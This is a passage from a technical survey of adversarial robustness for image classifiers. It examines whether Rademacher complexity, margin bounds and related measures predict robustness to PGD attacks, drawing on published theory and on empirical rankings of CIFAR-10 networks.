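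#### A bounded output can still flip

A function with bounded output can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Let f(x) = clip(Kx, [−1, 1]), where x is a single number and K = 1,000. The output stays between −1 and 1, but moving x from 0.001 to −0.001 changes it from 1 to −1.

The Rademacher complexity stays low no matter how steep the function is. Each function clip(wx, [−1, 1]) is monotonic, so it is a weighted average of step functions that jump once between −1 and 1. On n inputs, these step functions produce only 2n different patterns. The complexity of the whole class, over all w, is therefore at most √(2 ln(2n)/n), or about 0.02 for n = 50,000.

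The steep part does harm when the inputs are close to zero, because tiny changes can then flip the sign. If the inputs are all at −1 or +1, clip(2x, [−1, 1]) gives the same output after any change of up to 1/2. Applying this function to each coordinate in Nakkiran's first task works as well as rounding. Clipping can therefore make a classifier robust when the inputs to the clipped units lie well beyond the points where clipping begins. Rademacher complexity does not measure that distance, since a class with one function has complexity zero wherever the data lie.

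#### A linear classifier on 3,072 pixels

Complexity bounds can also use a different norm from the attacker's. For example, on images with 3,072 pixel values, the class of linear scores with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 has complexity at most c/√n if every image has ℓ₂ norm at most c. Yin and colleagues point out that the complexity of such a class does not depend explicitly on the number of pixels.

An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, which does depend on how many pixels the classifier uses. If all the weights have the same size, 1/√3072, then ‖w‖₁ is √3072, or about 55.4, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 1.74. If all the weight is on one pixel, the same attack can shift it by only 0.031. Both classifiers belong to the same class and have the same complexity bound, but the first is 55 times as sensitive to the attack. Random noise would not reveal this difference.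 Moving every pixel up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the equal-weight score by only about 0.031, because most of the changes cancel out.

### Why complexity has to be compared with the margin

Dividing every score of a trained network by 1,000 also divides the Rademacher complexity of the scores by 1,000. But the network still makes the same decision on every input, clean or perturbed. The protected radius also stays the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor.

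The bound on classification error doesn't improve either. If we divide the chosen margin m by 1,000 as well, neither the complexity term nor the share of training examples with a margin of at most m changes. If we instead leave m at, for example, 1, the complexity term falls, but an example whose margin was 3 now has a margin of 0.003 and counts as an error. Yu and colleagues' complexity result for RCR-AF contains no margin, so a smaller value could simply reflect smaller scores.

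Dividing complexity by the margin is necessary but not sufficient to make it a measure of robustness. In Nakkiran's task with 40,000 coordinates, the inputs have length 200. If we scale the equal weights so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, the average margin is 4 and the bound on complexity divided by margin is 200/(4√n). This is 0.22 with 50,000 training examples and 0.022 with five million. In both cases the attacker can shift the score by 100, which is 25 times the average margin. More data makes the training error a better estimate of the test error without making a given classifier harder to fool.

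### Robust classifiers from very rich classes

A nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest stored example. If we store n distinct images and allow every possible labelling, the resulting class of rules can produce any pattern of labels on those images. Its Rademacher complexity on them is the maximum possible, so the standard bound is uninformative.

Such a rule can still be robust. Suppose the nearest stored image with the right label is at distance a from the input, and the nearest with a different label is at distance b. Moving the input by δ changes each distance by at most δ, so a change smaller than (b − a)/2 cannot alter the decision.

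Images of different classes in the standard datasets are far enough apart for this to matter. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that every CIFAR-10 training image is at least 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm from every training image of another class. A nearest-neighbour rule is therefore robust on the training images up to 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. After they set aside a few duplicates and noisy images, the separation was at least three times the usual budget in all four datasets they examined.

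For robustness on new images, the classes must be separated and each image must also be close to a stored image of its own class. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart, but their classifier measures distances to the whole of each class, including images that nobody has collected. An input has distance zero to its own class and at least 2r to any other, so a change smaller than r leaves it closest to its own class. They note that this classifier matches the nearest-neighbour rule only in the limit of infinite data or when the full extent of each class is known.

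*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares nearest neighbours with a robust network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, perturbed images reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, but nearest neighbours still classified 78% of them correctly. This comparison favours nearest neighbours, since an attack designed for nearest neighbours produces quite different images, in which the digits began to look like the target class.

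The separation between classes is essential. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) studies classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest training examples. If k stays fixed as the data grow, the classifier has no robustness in regions where both labels occur. The paper proves that robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier when k is at least of order √(dn ln n), where d is the number of input values and n is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 this is about 41,000 of the 50,000 training images, ignoring the constant factor.

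Robustness may even require a rich class, in which case shrinking the class can remove every robust classifier from it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, measure richness by the number of weights in a ReLU network. About nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify n well-separated d-dimensional training examples robustly. But the network may need a number of weights exponential in d to get a low robust error on new data, even if a linear classifier can separate the two classes and the attacker's budget is arbitrarily small. This is a worst-case result and may not apply to photographs.

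### From robustness to generalisation

An implication does hold in the other direction, for a particular kind of robustness. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm (N, τ)-robust if we can divide the space of labelled examples into N cells, without looking at the training data, so that the following holds: whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the trained classifier's losses on the two differ by at most τ. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − p

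|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ τ + M √( (2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p)) / n )

The proof compares the data source with the training sample cell by cell. With enough examples, the share of training examples in each cell is close to the cell's true probability, and the square-root term bounds the total mismatch. Within a cell that contains training examples, a new example's loss differs from a training example's loss by at most τ.

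With 50,000 training examples, M = 1 and p = 0.01, the square root is about 0.05 for 100 cells and reaches 1 at around 36,000 cells. Splitting the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values in half would give 2³⁰⁷² cells, so the bound is useful for images only if they occupy a tiny part of pixel space.

This notion of robustness differs from resistance to attack, because two inputs can be very close and still lie in different cells. Xu and Mannor describe a rule that divides the inputs into N cells of any shape and labels each cell by a majority vote of its training examples. With two classes, the rule is (2N, 0)-robust, which means that losses within a cell don't differ. But if one cell ends at 0.5 and the next has the other label, moving an input from 0.4999 to 0.5001 flips the decision. The definition also requires only that losses within a cell be similar, not that they be low, and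 it applies only to cells that contain training examples. The theorem limits the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on unperturbed data, which is why Montasser and colleagues say that it can't be used to draw conclusions about robust learnability.

Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises, in the limit of large samples, if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness requires the average loss on a new set of examples to approach the average loss on the training set, except on collections of test sets whose total probability shrinks to zero. A network with an adversarial example next to every image can meet this condition, because ordinary test sets almost never contain those examples. The equivalence therefore does not show that generalisation implies resistance to an attacker who searches for them, which is the implication that the RCR-AF argument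 needs.

The same paper's result for neural networks depends on slopes. Suppose that every activation function has Lipschitz constant at most β and that the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to at most α. For a network with l layers and cells of width γ, the tolerance τ is (αβ)ˡγ. Capped and ordinary ReLUs both have β = 1, so the cap does not reduce τ. Here the cells are small neighbourhoods, and the limit on slopes also limits an attacker, so changing each input value by at most γ moves the output by at most (αβ)ˡγ.

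### Restrictions that improve both

The best argument for a link between complexity and robustness starts from this shared dependence on slopes. If a restriction lowers the limit on a network's Lipschitz constant by a larger factor than it lowers the margins, it enlarges the protected radius and tightens margin bounds such as the spectral bound.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger connection for the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most L. With the squared loss, the complexity of the losses under attack is at most eight times the complexity of the functions on clean inputs. For each function f in the class, the highest value of f within the attacker's reach of x is itself a function of x with Lipschitz constant at most L, so it is also in the class. The same is true of the lowest value. The worst loss within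 the attacker's reach of x is the larger of these two functions' ordinary losses at x. Taking the larger of the two contributes a factor of 2, and the slope of the squared loss contributes a factor of 4. The result doesn't apply to Montasser and colleagues' class because its classifiers can change their answer at a single point.

However, a bound of eight times the complexity is useful only when the complexity is small, and a Lipschitz limit alone does not guarantee that. If n inputs are at least 1 apart, we can place a bump of height +1 or −1 on each, matching its label, and let the bump fall linearly to zero at a distance of 1/2. The resulting function fits any labels, has Lipschitz constant 2, and keeps the right sign when an input moves by less than 1/2. The class with L = 2 therefore has complexity 1 on this sample, the maximum for functions with values between −1 and 1. The bound on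 the complexity of the losses under attack is then 8, which is uninformative because no class of losses between 0 and 4 can have complexity above 2.

The class becomes simple if we also limit the number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Such a function is unlikely to match random signs. For a single distribution of this kind and a finite class F of functions with values between −1 and 1, the complexity is at most a constant times the larger of 1/√n and

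L √( ln|F| / (nd) )

where |F| is the number of functions. Halving L halves this expression.

But a network that has to fit its training data cannot lower L indefinitely. If a network has p parameters of moderate size, rounding them to a fine grid makes ln|F| roughly p. Bubeck and Sellke prove that any such network that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as training examples, this bound is √d, or about 55 for inputs with 3,072 values. Lowering the bound to order 1 takes about nd parameters, roughly 150 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

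## What does complexity measured on perturbed inputs tell us?

Ordinary Rademacher complexity does not account for attacks because it depends only on a classifier's outputs on clean inputs. Measuring complexity on perturbed inputs instead gives a valid bound on the robust generalisation gap. But a small robust gap does not mean high robust accuracy, because a network that fails on every perturbed image in both training and testing has a gap of zero.

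### From clean losses to worst-case losses

For each loss function h in the class L, let h̃(x, y) be the largest value of h(x′, y) over all inputs x′ within the attacker's reach of x. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of these worst-case losses:

Rad(L̃) = (1/n) · E[ max over h in L of ( s₁h̃(x₁, y₁) + … + sₙh̃(xₙ, yₙ) ) ]

A worst-case loss is still a function of the clean image and its label, and it lies between 0 and 1 if h does. The standard bound therefore applies to it without a new proof. As Yin and colleagues state it, with probability at least 1 − p, every function f in the class satisfies

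R̃(f) ≤ R̃ₙ(f) + 2 Rad(L̃) + 3 √( ln(2/p) / 2n )

where R̃(f) is the robust error on new data and R̃ₙ(f) is the robust error on the training data.

An argument that clipping improves robustness needs this bound, but Yu and colleagues use the ordinary complexity. Even in this bound, the complexity limits only the gap between robust training and test error. The robust training error R̃ₙ(f) is a separate term that can be anything from 0 to 1.

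### Linear classifiers

Against a linear classifier, the worst ℓ∞ attack with budget ε shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. The clean margin is y(w·x), where the label y is +1 or −1 and w·x is the score, so

worst margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

The loss under attack is the ordinary loss at this lower margin. By the contraction lemma, it is enough to bound the complexity of the worst margins, which is

(1/n) · E[ max over w of ( s₁y₁(w·x₁) + … + sₙyₙ(w·xₙ) − ε‖w‖₁(s₁ + … + sₙ) ) ]

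Without the last term, this is the ordinary complexity of the linear scores. The last term depends on the random signs only through their sum, which is typically about √n in size. When the sum is negative, a function with a large ‖w‖₁ matches the signs better, so the attack gives the class an extra way to fit noise.

How much this adds depends on how large ‖w‖₁ can get. Suppose the class limits the weights by ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of the values |wⱼ|ᵖ. With d input values, ‖w‖₁ can then be as large as W·d^(1−1/p), and Yin and colleagues prove that

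ordinary complexity ≤ adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + εW·d^(1−1/p)/√n

They also prove that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times the added term, so the growth with dimension is not a weakness of the proof. The added term grows with √d when p = 2 and does not grow with d when p = 1.

On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, n is 50,000 and the usual ε is 8/255. With W = 1, the added term is at most 0.0078 for p = 2 and at most 0.00014, about 55 times smaller, for p = 1. Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 have length about 30. At that length, the ordinary complexity for p = 2 is at most 0.134, and the attack adds only about 6% to that bound because the length of an image also grows with its number of pixels. If the inputs had length 1, the bound on the ordinary complexity would be 0.0045, which is smaller than the added term.

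The attack can do more damage by raising the training error, since it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ on every training image. Limiting ‖w‖₁ to 1 prevents most of this loss, but a classifier with evenly spread weights and ‖w‖₂ = 1 must then shrink its weights by a factor of 55, which also shrinks the clean margin. The limit therefore helps only if a fairly small number of pixels carry enough of the signal.

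Yin and colleagues used MNIST to test how input dimension affects robust generalisation. They compared the original 784-pixel images with versions of 196 and 3,136 pixels. In the largest version, each original pixel became four pixels with half its value, which kept the image's Euclidean norm the same. The robust generalisation gap of adversarially trained linear classifiers grew with the number of pixels. This fits the theory, since the attacker could still change each pixel by the full ε while each pixel held less of the signal. Penalising ‖w‖₁ narrowed the gap for the linear classifiers, which were trained on 1,000 images, and for a four-layer ReLU network trained on all of MNIST.

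*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the result to other attacks and halved the constant in the upper bound. The added term depends on dimension because the limit on the weights does not match the attacker's norm. Against an ℓ2 attack, a limit on ‖w‖₂ is enough to remove this dependence.

### Surrogate losses

A network has no such simple formula for the worst perturbation, which depends on the image and on the weights of every layer. The earliest results for networks therefore replaced the worst-case loss with a larger one that is easier to analyse.

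Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, unfold the network into a tree with a separate branch for every path from the first hidden layer to the output. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such paths. On the tree, an imaginary attacker may choose a different perturbation for each path, while a real attacker must use the same perturbed image for all of them, so the loss on the tree is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. The complexity of the tree loss has an attack term proportional to ε, to the largest ‖w‖₁ of any unit in the first layer (for an ℓ∞ attack), and to a product of norms of the later layers.

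Yin and colleagues treat ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They bound the attacker's effect on the margin by solving a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Their bound also has no explicit dependence on dimension if the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights is bounded. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, add to the ordinary loss a penalty on the slopes of the scores. Their surrogate uses a straight-line approximation of the loss around each image, so the true worst-case loss can exceed the surrogate.

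The two earlier surrogates give valid upper bounds on robust test error, but not on the robust gap. Each bound adds a complexity term to the surrogate loss on the training set, which may be far higher than the robust training error. If a network had a robust training error near zero but a surrogate training loss near one, the bound would be uninformative however small the complexity term.

Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of the true worst-case loss for networks with one hidden layer. Their general result covers any activation function that passes through zero and has a finite Lipschitz constant, which includes a capped ReLU. This bound has an extra factor of about √(d × number of hidden units × ln 36). With 3,072 inputs and 64 hidden units, the factor is about 850, nearly four times √n for CIFAR-10. Their separate bound for ReLU units replaces this factor with quantities computed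 from the data, but its proof depends on the exact shape of the ReLU and does not apply to a capped one.

### Why the layer-by-layer proof breaks down

The covering argument behind the spectral bound covers the network's functions one layer at a time, which works because fixing the earlier layers also fixes the inputs to the next one. Under attack, fixing the earlier layers is not enough, because the worst perturbation of an image also depends on the weights of later layers, which are not yet fixed. Comparing two networks is also harder, because a cover uses the distance between two functions on the same input, and each network has its own worst perturbation.

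Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, solve the comparison problem with what they call an intermediate adversarial example. Suppose that network 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.9 on some image, reached at the perturbed image A, and that network 2 has a worst-case loss of 0.6 on the same image. Network 2's loss at A cannot exceed 0.6, because that is its highest loss anywhere within the attacker's reach. The two networks' losses at A therefore differ by at least 0.3, which is the difference between their worst-case losses. In general, the difference between two networks' worst-case losses is never larger than the difference between their ordinary losses at the worst point for the network with the higher worst-case loss.

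This removes the maximum from the comparison, but the point A still changes with the pair of networks. Xiao and colleagues therefore list weight matrices instead of layer outputs. If every matrix in one network is close to the corresponding matrix in another, the outputs are close on every input within the attacker's reach, so it does not matter where A lies. For a network with r layers, P weights in total and activation functions with slope at most 1, the result is

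adversarial complexity ≤ (24/√n) · B′ · √( P ln(3r) ) · M₁M₂⋯Mᵣ

Here B′ is an upper limit on the length of a perturbed input, and Mᵢ is an upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i. The formula applies to two classes and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1. The paper first circulated in 2022 and gave the first bound of this kind for deep networks. The bound's weakness is the factor √P, which is about 450 even for a network with 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units.

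*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced √P with a logarithm. It returned to the proof of the spectral bound, which builds an approximate matrix from a few randomly picked single-entry pieces, and introduced the uniform covering number. This is the length of the shortest list of matrices that works for every input in a given set, including every perturbed one.

Their definition is slightly too weak for their proof. It lets the choice of listed matrix depend on the input, but the proof needs a match at the intermediate adversarial example, which itself depends on the matrix chosen. The same random picks fix this. If the absolute weights of a matrix sum to a, the squared differences between its entries and those of the average of q random pieces sum to at most a²/q in expectation. Some listed matrix is therefore close to the original for all inputs at once, and the list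 does not need to be longer.

### Where the dimension remains

The 2024 bound has the same form as the spectral bound, with two substitutions. The weight norm bᵢ, which adds up the lengths of a matrix's rows, becomes aᵢ, the sum of the absolute values of all its weights. The input length c becomes the length of the longest perturbed input, which for an ℓ∞ attack is at most c + ε√d. Ignoring logarithms and a constant, the adversarial complexity is at most

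(c + ε√d) · k₁k₂⋯kᵣ · ( (a₁/k₁)^(2/3) + … + (aᵣ/kᵣ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) / √n

From this, the paper concludes that the complexities of standard and robust generalisation are "nearly identical".

Yin and colleagues had proved a lower limit that seems to contradict this. Consider all ReLU networks in which the product of the operator norms is at most Q, and suppose that every image has length c. The complexity of the worst-case margins is then at least a constant times

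Q · (c + ε√d) / √n

Both formulas contain ε√d, so they do not contradict each other. The 2024 paper removes the dimension from the bound except in the length of the perturbed inputs.

The two results also assume different limits on the weights. Yin and colleagues limit only the operator norms, so their class includes networks whose first layer spreads its weight evenly over all the pixels. The upper bound also depends on a₁, which for such a layer can be √d times the sum of the row lengths. If a₁ has to stay fixed as the number of pixels grows, the class no longer includes these networks, and the proof of the lower bound no longer works. Limiting ‖w‖₁ avoids the lower bound in the same way in the linear case.

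The two upper bounds are therefore "nearly identical" under suitable limits on the weights, but the complexities themselves are not in general. For example, Montasser and colleagues' class has zero ordinary complexity on its sample and the maximum complexity under attack.

### A robust gap of zero

Xiao and colleagues measured the ordinary and robust gaps of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They trained one version on clean images and another on images perturbed with 20-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255, and tested both with 40-step PGD.

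| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, clean images | 0% | 0% |
| Test error, clean images | 10.45% | 26.34% |
| Training error, perturbed images | 100% | 0.02% |
| Test error, perturbed images | 100% | 58.92% |
| Robust generalisation gap | 0 points | 58.90 points |

Choosing the network with the smaller robust gap would mean choosing the one that got every perturbed image wrong. That network had no robust gap, while the other had a gap of almost 59 points but got about 41% of the perturbed test images right.

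Adversarial complexity can also be low when a class performs badly. Suppose an attacker can make every classifier in the class misclassify every training image. Each classifier then has a worst-case loss of 1 on every training image, so the class has effectively one worst-case loss function and its adversarial complexity is zero. The bound is correct and tight, since it guarantees that robust test error will be close to the robust training error of 100%.

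The experiments with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, show the same thing within adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues tried a range of penalties on VGG-16, a slightly smaller network. The robust gap was smallest at penalties between 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error rose as the penalty grew. At 0.009 the network learned nothing, and its training and test errors were both 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. For most of their other experiments they used a penalty of 0.0005 because it gave the best robust accuracy, although it was at most a sixth of the penalties that gave the smallest gap.

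### Larger weights after adversarial training

The bounds suggest that adversarially trained networks have such large generalisation gaps partly because their weight norms are large relative to their margins. Xiao and colleagues multiplied the norms of all the layers together and divided the product by the margin that 95% of the training images exceed. This ratio was larger for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones for all four VGG networks they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most of the difference came from the weights, though the margins were also smaller.

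Weight decay reduced both the product of the norms and the robust gap. This is better evidence that the two are connected than the comparison between training methods, which differ in many other ways. Even with weight decay, the smallest product for an adversarially trained VGG-16 was 6.01 × 10¹², compared with 1.90 × 10¹² after standard training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a network needs large weights to fit perturbed images, but they did not test this.

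The bounds are also very loose. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10 they exceed 10⁹, although the gap cannot exceed 1, so they can at best rank networks. Xiao and colleagues go further and treat the gaps as roughly proportional to the bounds. The adversarially trained network has a gap of 26 points on clean images and 59 on perturbed ones, and they use this proportionality to attribute the difference to the factors that the attack adds to the bound. The largest is a factor for the network's width, which the 2024 proof shows is unnecessary. Without it, and with the same weights, the attack lengthens CIFAR-10 images by only about 6%. The smaller margins on perturbed images would have to account for the rest of the difference, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

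### What a cap could change

None of these papers analyses capped activations separately, but their proofs show where a cap would matter. The 2024 proof requires a limit on the length of the inputs to each layer that holds for every perturbed image. A cap limits the hidden activations for any image, including one perturbed by an attacker.

The earlier three-layer example had operator norms of 2, weight norms of 4 and inputs of length 10. Suppose the absolute weights in each layer also sum to 4, and the inputs have 3,072 values, so that an attack with budget 8/255 can raise their length to 11.74. Without a cap, each layer's term in the bound is 11.74 × 4 × 4 = 188, and the spectral factor is 976. With 64 units in each hidden layer and a cap of 0.1, the terms for layers 2 and 3 fall to 6.4 and 3.2, the same values as without an attack, and the factor falls to 238. The cap therefore tightens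 the adversarial bound by about three quarters, as it did the ordinary bound.

The first layer's term stays at 188, however low the cap. This term includes ε√d because the attacker changes the image before any unit can clip it. As with the ordinary bound, the cap does not change the limit on the Lipschitz constant, and the improvement helps only if the margins, now measured on perturbed images, shrink by less than the spectral factor.

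Capping the activations also leaves Yin and colleagues' lower bound on adversarial complexity in place. Their class restricts only the product of the layers' operator norms, so rescaling the weights can keep the hidden activations below any positive cap, even on perturbed images, without changing the function. If each layer's norm is limited separately, a low enough cap does reduce the adversarial complexity, because it forces all the scores towards zero.

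The bounds for general activation functions do not account for one way a cap could help. Suppose a first-layer unit has a cap of 1 and absolute weights that sum to 10. An attack with budget 8/255 can change the unit's input by at most 0.31, so if the clean input is 1.5, the output stays at 1. The proofs use only the activation function's largest slope, so the bounds do not shrink when an attack cannot change a unit's output.

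A cap can also change the robust training error, which the complexity does not measure. If a capped network can no longer fit the perturbed training images, its robust gap may shrink while its robust accuracy falls, as happened with strong weight decay.

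## Do complexity measures predict robustness in trained networks?

Complexity measures derived from generalisation bounds are poor predictors of which trained networks generalise well. A few correlate with the robust generalisation gap, but a network with a small gap can still lack robustness. The strongest case for capacity control is robust overfitting, where a network's robust accuracy on new images falls while its fit to the perturbed training images keeps improving.

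### Ranking networks by their ordinary gap

A very loose bound could still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). Their main analysis covers 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks, one for every combination of three choices for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). They trained every network to the same low training loss, so differences in test error came almost entirely from differences in the gap.

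They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs where the more complex network also has the larger gap, minus the share where it does not. A τ of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means chance, and −1 means a completely reversed ranking.

| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 23% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | 37% |
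| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 54% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 74% |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Sharpness depends on how much one can change the weights before the training error passes 10%.

The spectral bound, on which Yu and colleagues built their RCR-AF proof, did worst. On average, its ranking was backwards for each of the seven settings, most strongly for depth (−0.908). Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of operator norms. Stronger dropout usually narrowed the gap but was associated with larger norms.

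The path norm's τ could largely reflect network depth, because a measure that ranks networks by depth and otherwise at random would reach 0.362, almost as high. Jiang and colleagues therefore also averaged τ over small groups of networks that differ in a single setting. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11 and the path norm 0.311, so the path norm must capture more than depth.

A measure that predicts well on average can also fail completely on particular comparisons. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of network configurations that differ in one respect, such as having a depth of 2 or 3. They trained ten networks for each configuration and checked how often each of 24 measures correctly predicted which of the two had the larger generalisation gap. Across 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a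 dataset of photographed house numbers, every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of configurations. Some measures based on the layers' weight norms grew with the size of the training set, although more data generally shrinks the gap.

One problem with these measures is that they vary with details of training that hardly affect the error. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on small pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. The two optimisers gave similar test errors. A leading measure from the PAC-Bayes family, whose bounds average over random changes to the weights, was steadier but gave nearly the same values for three datasets of very different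 difficulty.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, report better results from combining two measures. They consider only pairs in which one network is both less sharp and less complex than the other, and count a failure when that network has the larger generalisation gap. When they pooled networks across architectures, optimisers or datasets, the best combinations failed in only 2% to 7% of these pairs. Those combinations measured sharpness over fairly large weight changes and complexity by the size of the network's scores on a fixed set of images. The failure rate was 15% to 33% when the complexity measure was the product of operator norms. For one architecture without batch normalisation, every combination failed in at least 27.7% of pairs.

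Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, not in error rate. Clipping can shrink the scores, but the success of score size as a predictor doesn't show that this would narrow the gap in error rate. If a network already classifies its training images correctly, doubling all its scores changes no decision but still widens the gap in loss. The training loss falls, and the test loss usually rises because the network's wrong predictions become more confident.

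Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between whether a measure explains generalisation and whether it is useful as a regulariser. Penalising large weights often improves test accuracy, even though weight size is a poor basis for ranking networks. Clipping may therefore still be useful when the rankings fail, but failed rankings weaken the inference that a network with a lower complexity value will generalise better.

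### Ranking networks by their robust gap

Jiang and colleagues could use the generalisation gap as a proxy for test error because all their networks fitted the training data. This does not work under adversarial attack, because networks differ widely in how well they fit perturbed training images.

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the corresponding study for robustness. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks at the usual budget of 8/255, varying eight settings that included the architecture, the training method, extra data and early stopping. Most of the networks had some form of adversarial training, and the rest had ordinary training. The networks' robust gaps under ten-step PGD ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

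The table gives Kendall's τ between several measures and the robust gap. The second column of numbers shows the average τ over groups of networks with the same architecture, and the third shows the average over groups with nearly the same loss on perturbed training images.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar training loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of operator norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
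| Product of the layers' overall weight sizes | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Margin on perturbed training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness measure, perturbed images | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.19 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Size of the loss gradient at the input | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

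The signs for the product of operator norms, the distance from the starting values and the flatness measure change between the first column and the last. The results in the last column vary from group to group, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.20. Only the results for the path norm and the input gradient are more than one and a half standard deviations from zero. The path norm is therefore the best complexity measure in the table, and Kim and colleagues report a τ of 0.68 for it in another analysis that accounts for the same loss.

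The product of operator norms has a negative correlation overall, but when Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the average correlation was positive for every setting except the architecture. The overall figure is misleading because it pools architectures with very different norms, which reversed the sign. Even the one-at-a-time averages are weak evidence, because their standard deviations range from 0.40 to 0.99.

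The margin has the highest correlation in the table, but with the opposite sign from what margin bounds suggest. Networks with larger margins on perturbed training images had larger robust gaps. The margin here is a difference between predicted probabilities and is not divided by a norm, so this does not directly test those bounds. Much of the effect is arithmetic, since a network that gets only 40% of perturbed training images right cannot have a gap above 40 points. Some networks got all of them right, but none exceeded 65% on test images, so every network with a perfect fit had a gap of at least 35 points. When the training loss is held nearly constant, the correlation drops from 0.79 to 0.13.

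Kim and colleagues found high robust accuracy on test images when the average loss on perturbed training images was between 0.5 and 1.0. Networks with a higher loss had not learned enough, and many with a lower loss had overfitted.

Results for the margin and the input gradient were similar across more than 100 published networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The path norm was a weaker predictor, with a τ of 0.02 across the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.24 within architectures. Kim and colleagues suspect that differences in activation functions affect the norms, which would make the norms especially unreliable for comparing a clipped network with an unclipped one. They used ten-step PGD because AutoAttack was too slow for so many networks, so gradient masking may have distorted some of the gaps.

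### Smoother networks with larger gaps

The negative correlation for the local Lipschitz constant means smoother networks tended to have larger robust gaps. Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a smaller comparison. For each test image, they searched within the attacker's budget for the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results under ten-step PGD. Robust training accuracy is the sum of robust test accuracy and the robust gap.

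| Training method | Local Lipschitz constant | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 25.26% | 21.32% | 3.94 |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 93.45% | 43.51% | 49.94 |
| TRADES | 13.05 | 91.23% | 48.58% | 42.65 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. The two robust methods made the network far smoother than ordinary training did, and produced a gap of more than 40 points.

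Smoothness alone does not explain the results. The network trained with a gradient penalty was almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one but had half the robust accuracy, because it fitted only a quarter of the perturbed training images.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout to see whether a standard remedy for overfitting would help. It narrowed the robust gap of every adversarial method they tried on CIFAR-10, with mixed effects on robust accuracy:

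| Training method | Change in robust training accuracy | Change in robust gap | Change in robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −6.33 | −5.89 | −0.44 |
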